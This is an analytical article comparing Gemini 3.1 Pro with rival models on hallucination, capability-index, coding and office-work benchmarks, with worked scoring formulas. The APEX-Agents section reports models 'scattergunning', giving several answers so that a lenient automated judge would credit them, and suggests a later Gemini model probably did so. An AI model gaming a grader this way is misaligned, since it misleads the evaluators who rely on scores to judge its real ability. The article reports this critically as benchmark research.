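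Gemini 3.1 Pro's run cost $72 more than Gemini 3 Pro's. One million extra output tokens would add only $12, so most of the increase presumably came from input. But small differences in these costs mean little. The $72 increase implies that Gemini 3 Pro's run cost $820, while The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported $988 for that model in January.

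Using fewer tokens also saves time. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing the average time per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.6 minutes, while the newer GPT-5.5 averaged 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.4, though both scored higher.

### Why the model gave fewer wrong answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's largest improvement on the index was in declining to answer when it didn't know. AA-Omniscience measures this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The model has no web access or other tools, and its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

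*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its grading with a question about the energy content of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct because it lacks the requested precision, 28.0 counts as wrong, and "I'm not certain" counts as declining to answer.

The test produces three main figures:

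- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer. The remainder includes partly correct answers as well as questions it declined.
- The Omniscience Index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It can range from −100 to 100.

Under the third measure, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer loses no points, so a model does best by always guessing. Jackson and colleagues cite research that attributes models' persistent hallucinations to this incentive.

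Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate of 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that it failed to answer correctly. DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but that can't be right, because the article also gave the model an accuracy of 54%, and the two figures would add up to more than 100%.

| Share of all questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
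|---|---|---|
| Correct | 54% | 53% |
| Wrong | 0.88 × 46% ≈ 40.5% | 0.50 × 47% = 23.5% |
| Declined or partly correct | 5.5% | 23.5% |
| Correct minus wrong | 13.5 | 29.5 |

The difference is 16 points, which matches the 17-point gain Artificial Analysis reported, allowing for rounding. The newer model answered no more of the 6,000 questions correctly, but it gave about 1,000 fewer wrong answers, which accounts for all of the gain.

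Gemini 3.1 Pro also declined selectively. Its "declined or partly correct" share was 18 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, while its accuracy was only one point lower. If Gemini 3 Pro had declined that many more questions at random, it would have lost about ten points of accuracy, since more than half of its attempts were correct. So 3.1 Pro seems fairly good at declining questions it would have got wrong. It may also have learned a few new facts, which would have offset some of the accuracy lost by declining, but the flat accuracy gives no sign of a large increase in knowledge.

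The flat accuracy also fits Google's disclosure that Gemini 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis noted in *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) that accuracy on this test closely tracks a model's size, and suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors. An update with the same base model and knowledge cutoff should know about as much.

The improvement brought Google level with its rivals. In January, the hallucination rate was 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51% for GPT-5.1 and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered nearly one in four questions wrong, even though it was instructed not to guess.

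This change also contributed to the model's first place on the Intelligence Index, where the hallucination rate had a weight of 6.25%. A fall of 38 points was therefore worth

38 × 0.0625 ≈ 2.4 points

That is about a quarter of the nine-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, the lead over Opus 4.6 would have been less than two points.

In The Decoder's own test of checking facts, rather than recalling them, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements in initial runs. It did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and worse than even Gemini 3 Pro. The Decoder gave few details, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a lower hallucination rate makes the model reliable in general.

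Newer models' hallucination rates aren't directly comparable with February's 50%. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to a revised set of 3,000 questions, dropping questions that had become too easy and correcting others that were ambiguous or wrong.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is designed to compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, which an ordinary average can't do reliably. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. A model earns a higher score by doing well on benchmarks where other models do poorly.

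Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three together, using only benchmark results, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

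For example, Epoch puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI, apparently the first version, at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. A model with an ECI of 156 should then score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 10.6)) ≈ 0.90, or 90%

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98%, the score the formula predicts for a model with an ECI of about 164. Its weaker results elsewhere lower its estimate, so one excellent puzzle score can't by itself put a model at the top of the ECI.

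Epoch AI gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 156, compared with 153 for Gemini 3 Pro, 156 for Opus 4.6 and 157 for GPT-5.2. A one-point difference is small. Near the middle of a benchmark's range, it corresponds to about five percentage points on a steep test such as ARC-AGI and about two on a shallower one.

The individual results help explain the order. These are seven of the nine that Epoch displays for Gemini 3.1 Pro:

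| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 51% | 21% | 60% |
| Mystery game puzzles | 34% | 25% | no result |
| Mathematics, first test | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Mathematics, second test | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 76% | 79% | no result |
| MirrorCode (coding) | 9% | 33% | no result |
| SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 74% | 47% | no result |

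Gemini and Opus differ by only a point on each of the other two tests, another game test and an image test. Across all nine tests, each model leads on four and they tie on one, so it makes sense that they have the same ECI. GPT-5.2 beats Gemini on all three tests for which Epoch displays both models' results.

Results on the tests missing from the GPT-5.2 column could raise or lower its index score. Epoch's method corrects for a benchmark's difficulty, but it assumes that one underlying ability produces all the scores, so it doesn't correct for a model being unusually good at the kinds of test it has taken. GPT-5.2's three displayed results are in chess and mathematics, and none is for factual recall, one of Gemini's strengths. The table only partly explains the index scores, because the index can also use benchmarks that the table doesn't show.

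Epoch's own figures show how unsettled the order is. A table that Epoch AI published in August 2026 gave these estimates:

| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3 to 163.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 152.5 to 163.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 151.2 to 160.3 |

GPT-5.2 was then behind both other models, but it is ahead of both in Epoch's later estimates. The models had not changed, but Epoch updates all its estimates as results come in. The intervals are about ten points wide and overlap almost completely. They probably overstate the uncertainty about the gaps between models, because any error in scaling scores above GPT-5's 150 would move all three in the same direction. Even so, a one-point lead is too small to show which model is better.

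Epoch also has a financial link to Google. Google DeepMind funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index's method, and some DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch says the index is its own independent product, and Google's model does worse on it than on the Artificial Analysis index.

### How the choice of tests decides first place

Across a wide range of models, the two indexes largely agree. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and a capability measure based on Artificial Analysis data for 118 model versions. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared the Intelligence Index with several other measures across 20 models and found rank correlations from 0.75, for ratings based on users' votes, to 0.97, for GPQA Diamond. Any sensible index will rank a strong model above a weak one,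 but even highly correlated indexes can disagree about the order of models only a few points apart.

The disagreements may arise because models have several abilities that don't always improve together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) looked for such abilities in Artificial Analysis's results using factor analysis, which groups tests whose scores tend to move together. Terminal-Bench Hard and AA-Omniscience mostly followed one factor, while GPQA Diamond and AA-LCR mostly followed another. Humanity's Last Exam was spread across three. Choosing the weights in an index therefore means deciding which abilities matter most.

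Artificial Analysis changed that decision in version 4.1, released in June 2026. It raised the weight of the Agents category from 25% to 34%, replaced three tests with harder versions and removed IFBench, which was saturated. The version 4.0 scores below are from 31 May, as copied in lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*.

| Model | Version 4.0, 31 May | Version 4.1, 16 June | Change |
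|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | −11 |

Gemini lost six points more than either of the newer models, so it went from four points behind Opus 4.8 to ten in about two weeks. The new version of the index gave more weight to the category in which Gemini had led no test in February. Harder tests probably also contributed, and the totals don't show how much each change mattered. The same change might have erased Gemini's four-point lead over Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.8 may have been better at agent tasks than Opus 4.6.

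Neither scale has a natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the size of each step depends on the statistical model's assumptions. Gemini's three-point gain on the ECI and nine-point gain on the Intelligence Index therefore can't show which evaluator saw the greater improvement. Scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index aren't comparable either. By November 2026, Artificial Analysis had removed or revised all ten tests behind Gemini's 57.

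## Coding tests

The coding rows in Google's launch table cover self-contained problems, repairs to existing software and jobs in a terminal.

| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Elo rating) | 2887 | 2439 | — | — | 2393 | — |
| SciCode | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% | 52% | — |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.6% | 76.2% | 80.8% | 79.6% | 80.0% | — |
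| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 54.2% | 43.3% | — | — | 55.6% | 56.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Terminus-2 harness | 68.5% | 56.9% | 65.4% | 59.1% | 54.0% | 64.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro leads every row except the two on repairs, where it is close behind.

### Self-contained problems

LiveCodeBench Pro takes its problems from programming contests, including Codeforces contests and the main international competitions for school and university students. Each problem statement contains everything the solver needs. The solver writes one short program, and an automatic judge runs it on test inputs.

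The results are Elo ratings, so the gap between two models predicts how often one would beat the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Pro is 448 points, which on the usual Elo scale implies a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−448/400)) ≈ 0.93, or 93%

Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 is slightly larger, but GPT-5.2 is the only rival in that row, and it was not OpenAI's best coding model. Mowshowitz also wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Gemini was "dominating" the test but that Opus and Codex weren't really there.

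*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), an independent comparison that does include Opus, used problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished near the top alongside Opus 4.6 and the newer GPT-5.4, and ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. These results support the large improvement over Gemini 3 Pro, but cast doubt on whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would have led Opus by hundreds of points on contest problems.

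Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59% on SciCode, a scientific coding test, seven points higher than both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis got the same score in its own tests. Gemini 3 Pro scored three points lower than 3.1 Pro, so most of this lead existed before the update.

Contests are useful as tests because organisers keep writing new problems. For Deep Think's Codeforces rating, Google used 222 problems from April to October 2025, all later than the model's January 2025 knowledge cutoff. However, contest problems leave out most of what programmers do. Contestants start with an empty file, never have to understand anyone else's code, and can discard the program once it passes.

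### One repair, from issue to hidden tests

The SWE-Bench tests use real faults in public software. Each task in SWE-Bench Verified comes from an issue, or problem report, that developers have already resolved in one of 12 Python projects. One task concerns Django, a popular toolkit for building websites:

1. The model receives a report that Django accepts usernames ending in a newline, the invisible character that starts a new line. It also gets Django's code as it stood before the repair.
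2. The model searches the code and finds the pattern for valid usernames, `^[\w.@+-]+$`. The `$` is meant to mark the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final newline. "maria" followed by a newline therefore passes.
3. The model replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. It has to do this twice, because Django has separate rules for plain English letters and for international characters.
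4. The testers run checks that the model has never seen. Some fail on the old code and should now pass, such as a check that Django rejects the name with the newline. Others passed before and must still pass, which shows that the repair hasn't broken anything else.

The model gets credit only if every check passes.

SWE-Bench Verified has 500 tasks, so Gemini's 0.2-point deficit against Opus 4.6 is one task. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the scores in the table are too close to rank Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the two Claude models on this test.

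Epoch AI ran its own version with the same simple harness for each model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the model takes one action at a time, sees the result, and gets a reminder of how many tokens it has left. Epoch cut off internet access and deleted each project's later history so that a model couldn't look up the actual fix. It used 484 of the tasks because the rest did not run reliably on its computers.

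In these runs by Epoch AI, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76%, three points above Gemini 3 Pro and three below Opus 4.6. Both differences are only about one standard error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.6 points lower in Epoch's harness than in Google's table, while Opus scored 1.8 points lower, but the difference between those drops could also be chance.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

On 23 February 2026, four days after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-Bench Verified scores. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by paying engineers to screen an older collection of tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave two reasons for the decision.

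One was that many of the hidden tests were unfair. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its older model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the issue, so a programmer could fix the problem correctly and still fail by choosing a different name. Another task describes one problem, but its tests check for fixes to three.

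The faulty tasks come to 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

The leading models scored about 80% in February, close to that limit, but later models scored far above it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 97% for Claude Opus 5 in September 2026. If Vals AI ran all 500 tasks, that model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI had called extremely difficult or impossible.

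Some models may have inferred the developers' naming habits from nearby code, and OpenAI may have judged some tasks too harshly. But OpenAI's other reason suggests a simpler explanation, that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some original repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django username repair, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's identification number.

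OpenAI did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the repairs had been public for years, and it would be surprising if Google had kept them out of the training data of only one Gemini 3 model. Because contamination affected all three companies' models, it casts more doubt on the scores of about 80% than on the finding that the models were close. It may also have hidden real differences between them. AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reported that the top models were nearly six points apart on issues filed in January and February 2026, compared with 1.3 points on SWE-Bench Verified. Some of that spread could be due to chance if there were few issues.

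### The harder repair test

OpenAI recommended that companies switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro trails GPT-5.3-Codex by 2.6 points on this test, or about 19 tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in three. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 10.9 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of more than four standard errors. This is the best evidence in Google's table that the update made the model better at working on existing software.

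The comparison with OpenAI also depends on the harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes runs of several models in Terminus-2, which gives a model nothing but a command line:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 57.7% |

Opus leads by six points in the common harness but trails by four on the companies' own figures. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% when the center ran it in Codex, so OpenAI's harness explains a good part of its reported score. Google seems to have used its own software as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation*, from May 2026, reports that Google ran SWE-Bench Pro in an internal version of Antigravity, its coding product, and averaged five runs. If Google did the same in February, a gap of 2.6 points is very weak evidence of a difference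 between the models themselves.

OpenAI soon found problems with SWE-Bench Pro too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Some tests were again too strict, which could lower a score, and others checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which could raise it. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

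Google also left SWE-Bench Verified out of its coding tests for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, though it included SWE-Bench Pro. The tables that Google DeepMind now publishes for its Gemini 4 models include neither. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-Bench Verified on new models, and Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Even fair tests would miss some of what makes a repair acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four people who maintain software used in SWE-Bench Verified to review 296 AI-written repairs without telling them who had written each one. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted that figure for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written repairs that projects had adopted.

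Some rejected repairs were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. The repairs came from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, so the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be quite different. METR also gave those models no chance to respond to criticism, as a human programmer could. Still, a score of 80.6% doesn't mean a project could adopt four out of five of Gemini's repairs unchanged.

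### Terminal work and the effect of the harness

Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests a wider range of jobs than the repair benchmarks, including setting up systems, analysing data and training small models. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes its 89 handmade tasks. Each has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, automatic tests and a reference solution that shows the task is possible. In an example from Vals AI, the agent has to train a model to classify Yelp reviews. The model must be smaller than 150 MB and reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent hasn't seen.

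Terminus-2, the common harness, is deliberately simple. The model repeatedly sends keystrokes to an open terminal, reads the output and decides what to type next. GPT-5.3-Codex scores lower than Gemini with this harness, but with OpenAI's own it solves about 11 more of the 89 tasks than it does with Terminus-2, which puts it ahead of Gemini.

Google's table has no result for Gemini in a more elaborate harness, but other developers built some. Codesota's *TongAgents / Gemini 3.1 Pro* and Codesota's *Terminus-KIRA / Gemini 3.1 Pro* record two results from the public leaderboard in April 2026:

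| Model | Harness | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | TongAgents | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Codex | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-KIRA | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus-2 | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Terminus-2 | 64.7% |

A better harness therefore helped Gemini about as much as Codex helped OpenAI's model. Gemini trailed GPT-5.3-Codex running in Codex at least partly because it lacked suitable software around it. Customers who used Gemini in Google's own coding products would not necessarily have got the benefit of the better harness.

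The TongAgents result may overstate Gemini's ability, because the tasks are public and a developer can adjust a harness until it does well on those 89. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reduces this risk by having its agents improve a harness on 36 of the tasks and keeping the other 53 for the final test. It isn't clear whether the TongAgents developers took a similar precaution.

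The lead in the common harness is also weak evidence because the test has so few tasks. Gemini leads GPT-5.3-Codex by 3.8 points, but its score has a standard error of about five points. Gemini's lead on Terminal-Bench Hard is weak evidence too, since that test is even smaller and Artificial Analysis put Gemini's 54% only slightly ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*TerminalWorld* (2026) criticises tests of this type for using tasks that often differ from developers' real work, so a high score may not predict how well an agent handles routine jobs. Scores also still depend on the harness. On SWE-sweep, a newer coding test, Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 4 Neon leads GPT-6.2 Sol by 39.0% to 8.3% when each model runs in its maker's harness, but by only 12.8% to 11.6% when both run in a shared one.

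### How long a task the model can complete

METR measures coding ability in human working time. It pays skilled programmers to do more than a hundred software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In its basic form, the curve gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

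METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro to its results on 15 April 2026. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) lists the model's estimated time horizon as 384 minutes, or 6.4 hours. The estimates for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 are between 5.7 and 5.9 hours, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12.0 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the 6.4-hour figure describes the difficulty of the task and that agents usually finish much faster than people when they succeed, so the figure doesn't mean that Gemini can work unattended for that long. The human times also come from people new to the code, who need longer than a colleague who knows it well. Tasks near the horizon don't all have even odds of success. On tasks about as long as its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on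 the rest.

METR tries out harnesses on a small set of tasks and chooses a suitable one for each model, so Gemini's result should suffer less from unsuitable software than its scores in Terminus-2 or Epoch's simple loop. The estimate still depends on the statistics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a different statistical model predicted success better overall than the standard curve. METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Opus 4.6 is approaching that level. Gemini's half-hour advantage over the OpenAI models is too small to mean much. Opus's lead over Gemini is harder to dismiss because its horizon is nearly twice as long.

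Gemini's clearest coding gains are therefore on self-contained problems, while on repairs to real software it was roughly level with its rivals. Reinforcement learning can explain at most part of this difference, because it favours problems with answers that a program can check, and repairs come with automatic tests too. Developers who tried the model described a similar split, praising its single answers but complaining about longer agent sessions. Gemini may be weaker than Opus 4.6 at software work, since it had a shorter time horizon and finished far behind on MirrorCode, Epoch's other software-engineering test.

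## Tests built from office work and tool use

Two tests of office work gave opposite results for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came first on APEX-Agents, which checks whether a model's answers meet experts' criteria, but finished well behind its rivals on GDPval-AA, which compares finished pieces of work in pairs. Google included both in its launch table:

| Model | APEX-Agents | GDPval-AA (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|
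| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.5% | 1317 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.8% | 1606 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 1462 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 1195 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | — | 1633 |

Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rank in the same order on both tests, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro changes position. GLM-5 also beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on GDPval-AA, with a rating of 1413 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* as of 6 March 2026.

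### APEX-Agents: meeting every criterion

APEX-Agents comes from Mercor, a company that pays professionals to produce data for AI developers. According to *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), 256 experts with an average of almost 13 years' experience built the test. Teams acted out a client project for five to ten days, with one person playing the customer, and produced the emails, research, spreadsheets and slides for it. The test has 33 of these projects, called "worlds", with an average of 166 files each.

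The experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of about 1.4 hours per task.

Inside the world, the model can use nine applications, including mail, chat, spreadsheets and a tool for running code, but it can't search the web. In one of the shorter tasks, it has to give a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places. To do this, it must divide the share price implied by one file by the earnings per share in another. Most tasks end with a written reply, and only 58 of the 480 require the model to create or edit a file.

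Each task has between one and ten true-or-false criteria, which cover only what the answer must contain. Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper Google model, checks the answer against each criterion separately, and the tested model passes only if its answer meets them all. Vidgen and colleagues found that this judge agreed with human experts on 98.5% of 747 judgements. In the original study, each model tried every task eight times, and its score was the average pass rate.

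A score of 33.5% means that Gemini 3.1 Pro would complete about one task in three on a single attempt. Its 3.7-point lead over Opus 4.6 is borderline, because in Vidgen and colleagues' paired comparisons of earlier models, gaps of about three points could have been chance, but a gap of 4.6 points probably was not.

The 15-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro is much too large to be chance, but the way the experts wrote the tasks may have inflated it. The experts could see answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro as they worked, and used them to make the tasks harder. Those three models all scored about 18%, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the experts did not use, scored 23% and 24%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 may both have benefited in the same way, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

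Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed five tasks that no earlier model had completed, or about 1% of the test. Gemini 3 Flash stayed ahead of it in law, however, and that reveals where most of the improvement came from. Flash had scored 25.9% in law in January. If that score still stood, 3.1 Pro scored no more than 25.9% there, compared with 23.9% for 3 Pro. The three professions count equally, so its average in banking and consulting must have been at least

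(3 × 33.5 − 25.9) / 2 = 37.3%

Gemini 3 Pro had averaged 15.6% in those two. The update therefore seems to have more than doubled the score in the professions that involve the most calculation, but changed it little in law.

### A flaw in the grading, and later scores

In July 2026, Mercor discovered that some models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one. The judge checked whether the right information was present, so a model could pass if any of its answers was correct. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. They introduced a judge that gives such answers no credit, and some older models' scores fell by more than 20%.

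Bennett and colleagues did not name those models, so we can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was among them. Gemini 3 Pro's final answers averaged only 191 tokens, or about 140 words, which leaves little room for hedging. A later Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, probably did hedge. Mercor's *Gemini 3.5 Flash tops all APEX-Agents leaderboards* reported a score of 49.6%, yet Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* named Claude Opus 5 the new leader with 43.5%, after Mercor had removed the scores of models that hedged.

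Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on the revised test in September 2026, at 68.6%. This is about twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's February score, but part of the difference comes from the revision. Mercor had cut the test to 240 tasks and added missing information to the files, which raised scores overall.

### GDPval-AA: comparing finished work

Artificial Analysis built GDPval-AA from GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI developed with experienced professionals. GDPval's public part has 220 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, so it covers a much wider range of work than APEX-Agents.

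In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the model acts as the sound technician for a touring band. It has to produce a one-page PDF that shows venues where everything goes on stage, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones, drums and speakers, labels for five musicians, and numbered lists of the sound inputs and outputs. A model could get every connection right and still produce a page that a stage crew would struggle to read.

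Models run in Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's own harness, which gives them a command line and web access. The version used in February allowed up to 100 turns. Gemini 3 Pro then judged two models' submissions for the same task, with the models' identities hidden, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Artificial Analysis calculated the Elo ratings from many of these comparisons.

Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1633 − 1317 = 316 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, so by the usual Elo formula, the share of comparisons that Gemini should win is

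1 / (1 + 10^(316/400)) ≈ 0.14, or 14%

The same formula gives Gemini 16% against Opus 4.6, 30% against GPT-5.2 and 67% against Gemini 3 Pro. The update therefore improved Gemini's office work, but not enough to catch Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes a later version of the test, counts a tie as half a win. If the February version did the same, 14% could mean 14 wins in 100 comparisons, or 8 wins and 12 ties. The ratings have margins of error of about 30 points for Gemini and 40 for Sonnet. Combining them gives a range of roughly 11% to 18%, so chance does not explain Gemini's deficit.

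However, an Elo rating only compares models with each other, so a low-rated model's work may still have been usable. A client might have accepted both of the submissions being compared.

*Gemini Takes the Lead* reported GDPval-AA scores of 40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57% for Sonnet 4.6. These percentages, which are not shares of tasks completed, seem to be rescaled Elo ratings. Artificial Analysis now uses the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000 for a related test, and applying it to the two models' Elo ratings gives 41% and 57%.

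### Why the two tests disagree

The disagreement began before Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three earlier models had almost the same score on APEX-Agents, but their GDPval-AA ratings in March were far apart:

| Model | APEX-Agents | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 1400 |
| GPT-5 | 18.3% | 1307 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 1201 |

By these ratings, the judge would prefer Opus 4.5's work to Gemini 3 Pro's about 76% of the time, even though the two did equally well on APEX-Agents. A good explanation should therefore apply to Google's models generally, not only to the February update.

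The two tests use different harnesses, which might explain Gemini's different results. Artificial Analysis has also run most of the APEX-Agents tasks in Stirrup, and its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* lists 47.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Mercor reported 49.6%, so Stirrup doesn't seem to put Google's models at a serious disadvantage. Opus 4.6 scored 33.0% in Stirrup, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko, compared with 29.8% in Google's table. A change of that size could erase most of Gemini's lead on APEX-Agents, but it would not explain why Gemini was so far behind on GDPval-AA.

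Other test conditions can also affect APEX-Agents scores. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which ran the tasks with different sets of tools, warns that its scores are not comparable with Mercor's, partly because Mercor's public leaderboard uses maximum reasoning.

On GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Pro was rated 1201 in Stirrup but 972 when Artificial Analysis tested it through Google's subscription app. The apps from Anthropic and OpenAI also scored below Stirrup, by about 80 to 90 points. Customers who used Gemini in the app might therefore have had worse results than its Stirrup rating suggests.

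The automated judges are a less likely cause, since both were Gemini models in February and any favouritism should have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis tested its judge extensively and found no such bias, according to notes on an interview with the firm's founders (*Artificial Analysis*).

A judge could still give more weight to length or polish than a client would, and this is harder to check than whether an answer contains the right number. Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, criticised the next version of GDPval-AA for relying on AI judges.

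The remaining explanation is that the tests reward different things. A terse reply with the right figure gets full marks on APEX-Agents, but on GDPval-AA it could lose to one that is better organised, more thorough or easier to use. The results for Claude models are consistent with this. Opus 4.6 was rated 1606 on GDPval-AA with reasoning and 1579 without it, both far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of Claude's advantage on this test must therefore come from something other than long reasoning, the ability Google emphasised in its announcement. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more, raising its rating from 1235 to 1462.

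Formatting may be part of that advantage, but the evidence is indirect. Models generally did worse on the APEX-Agents tasks that required a file. Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 scored about five points lower on them, and GPT-5.2 scored about seven points lower. Flash still came first on those tasks, so Google's models were not especially bad at producing files. However, APEX-Agents checks a file's extracted contents against the criteria, so a badly laid-out spreadsheet can pass. The current GDPval-AA judges receive documents as images as well as text, so appearance can count.

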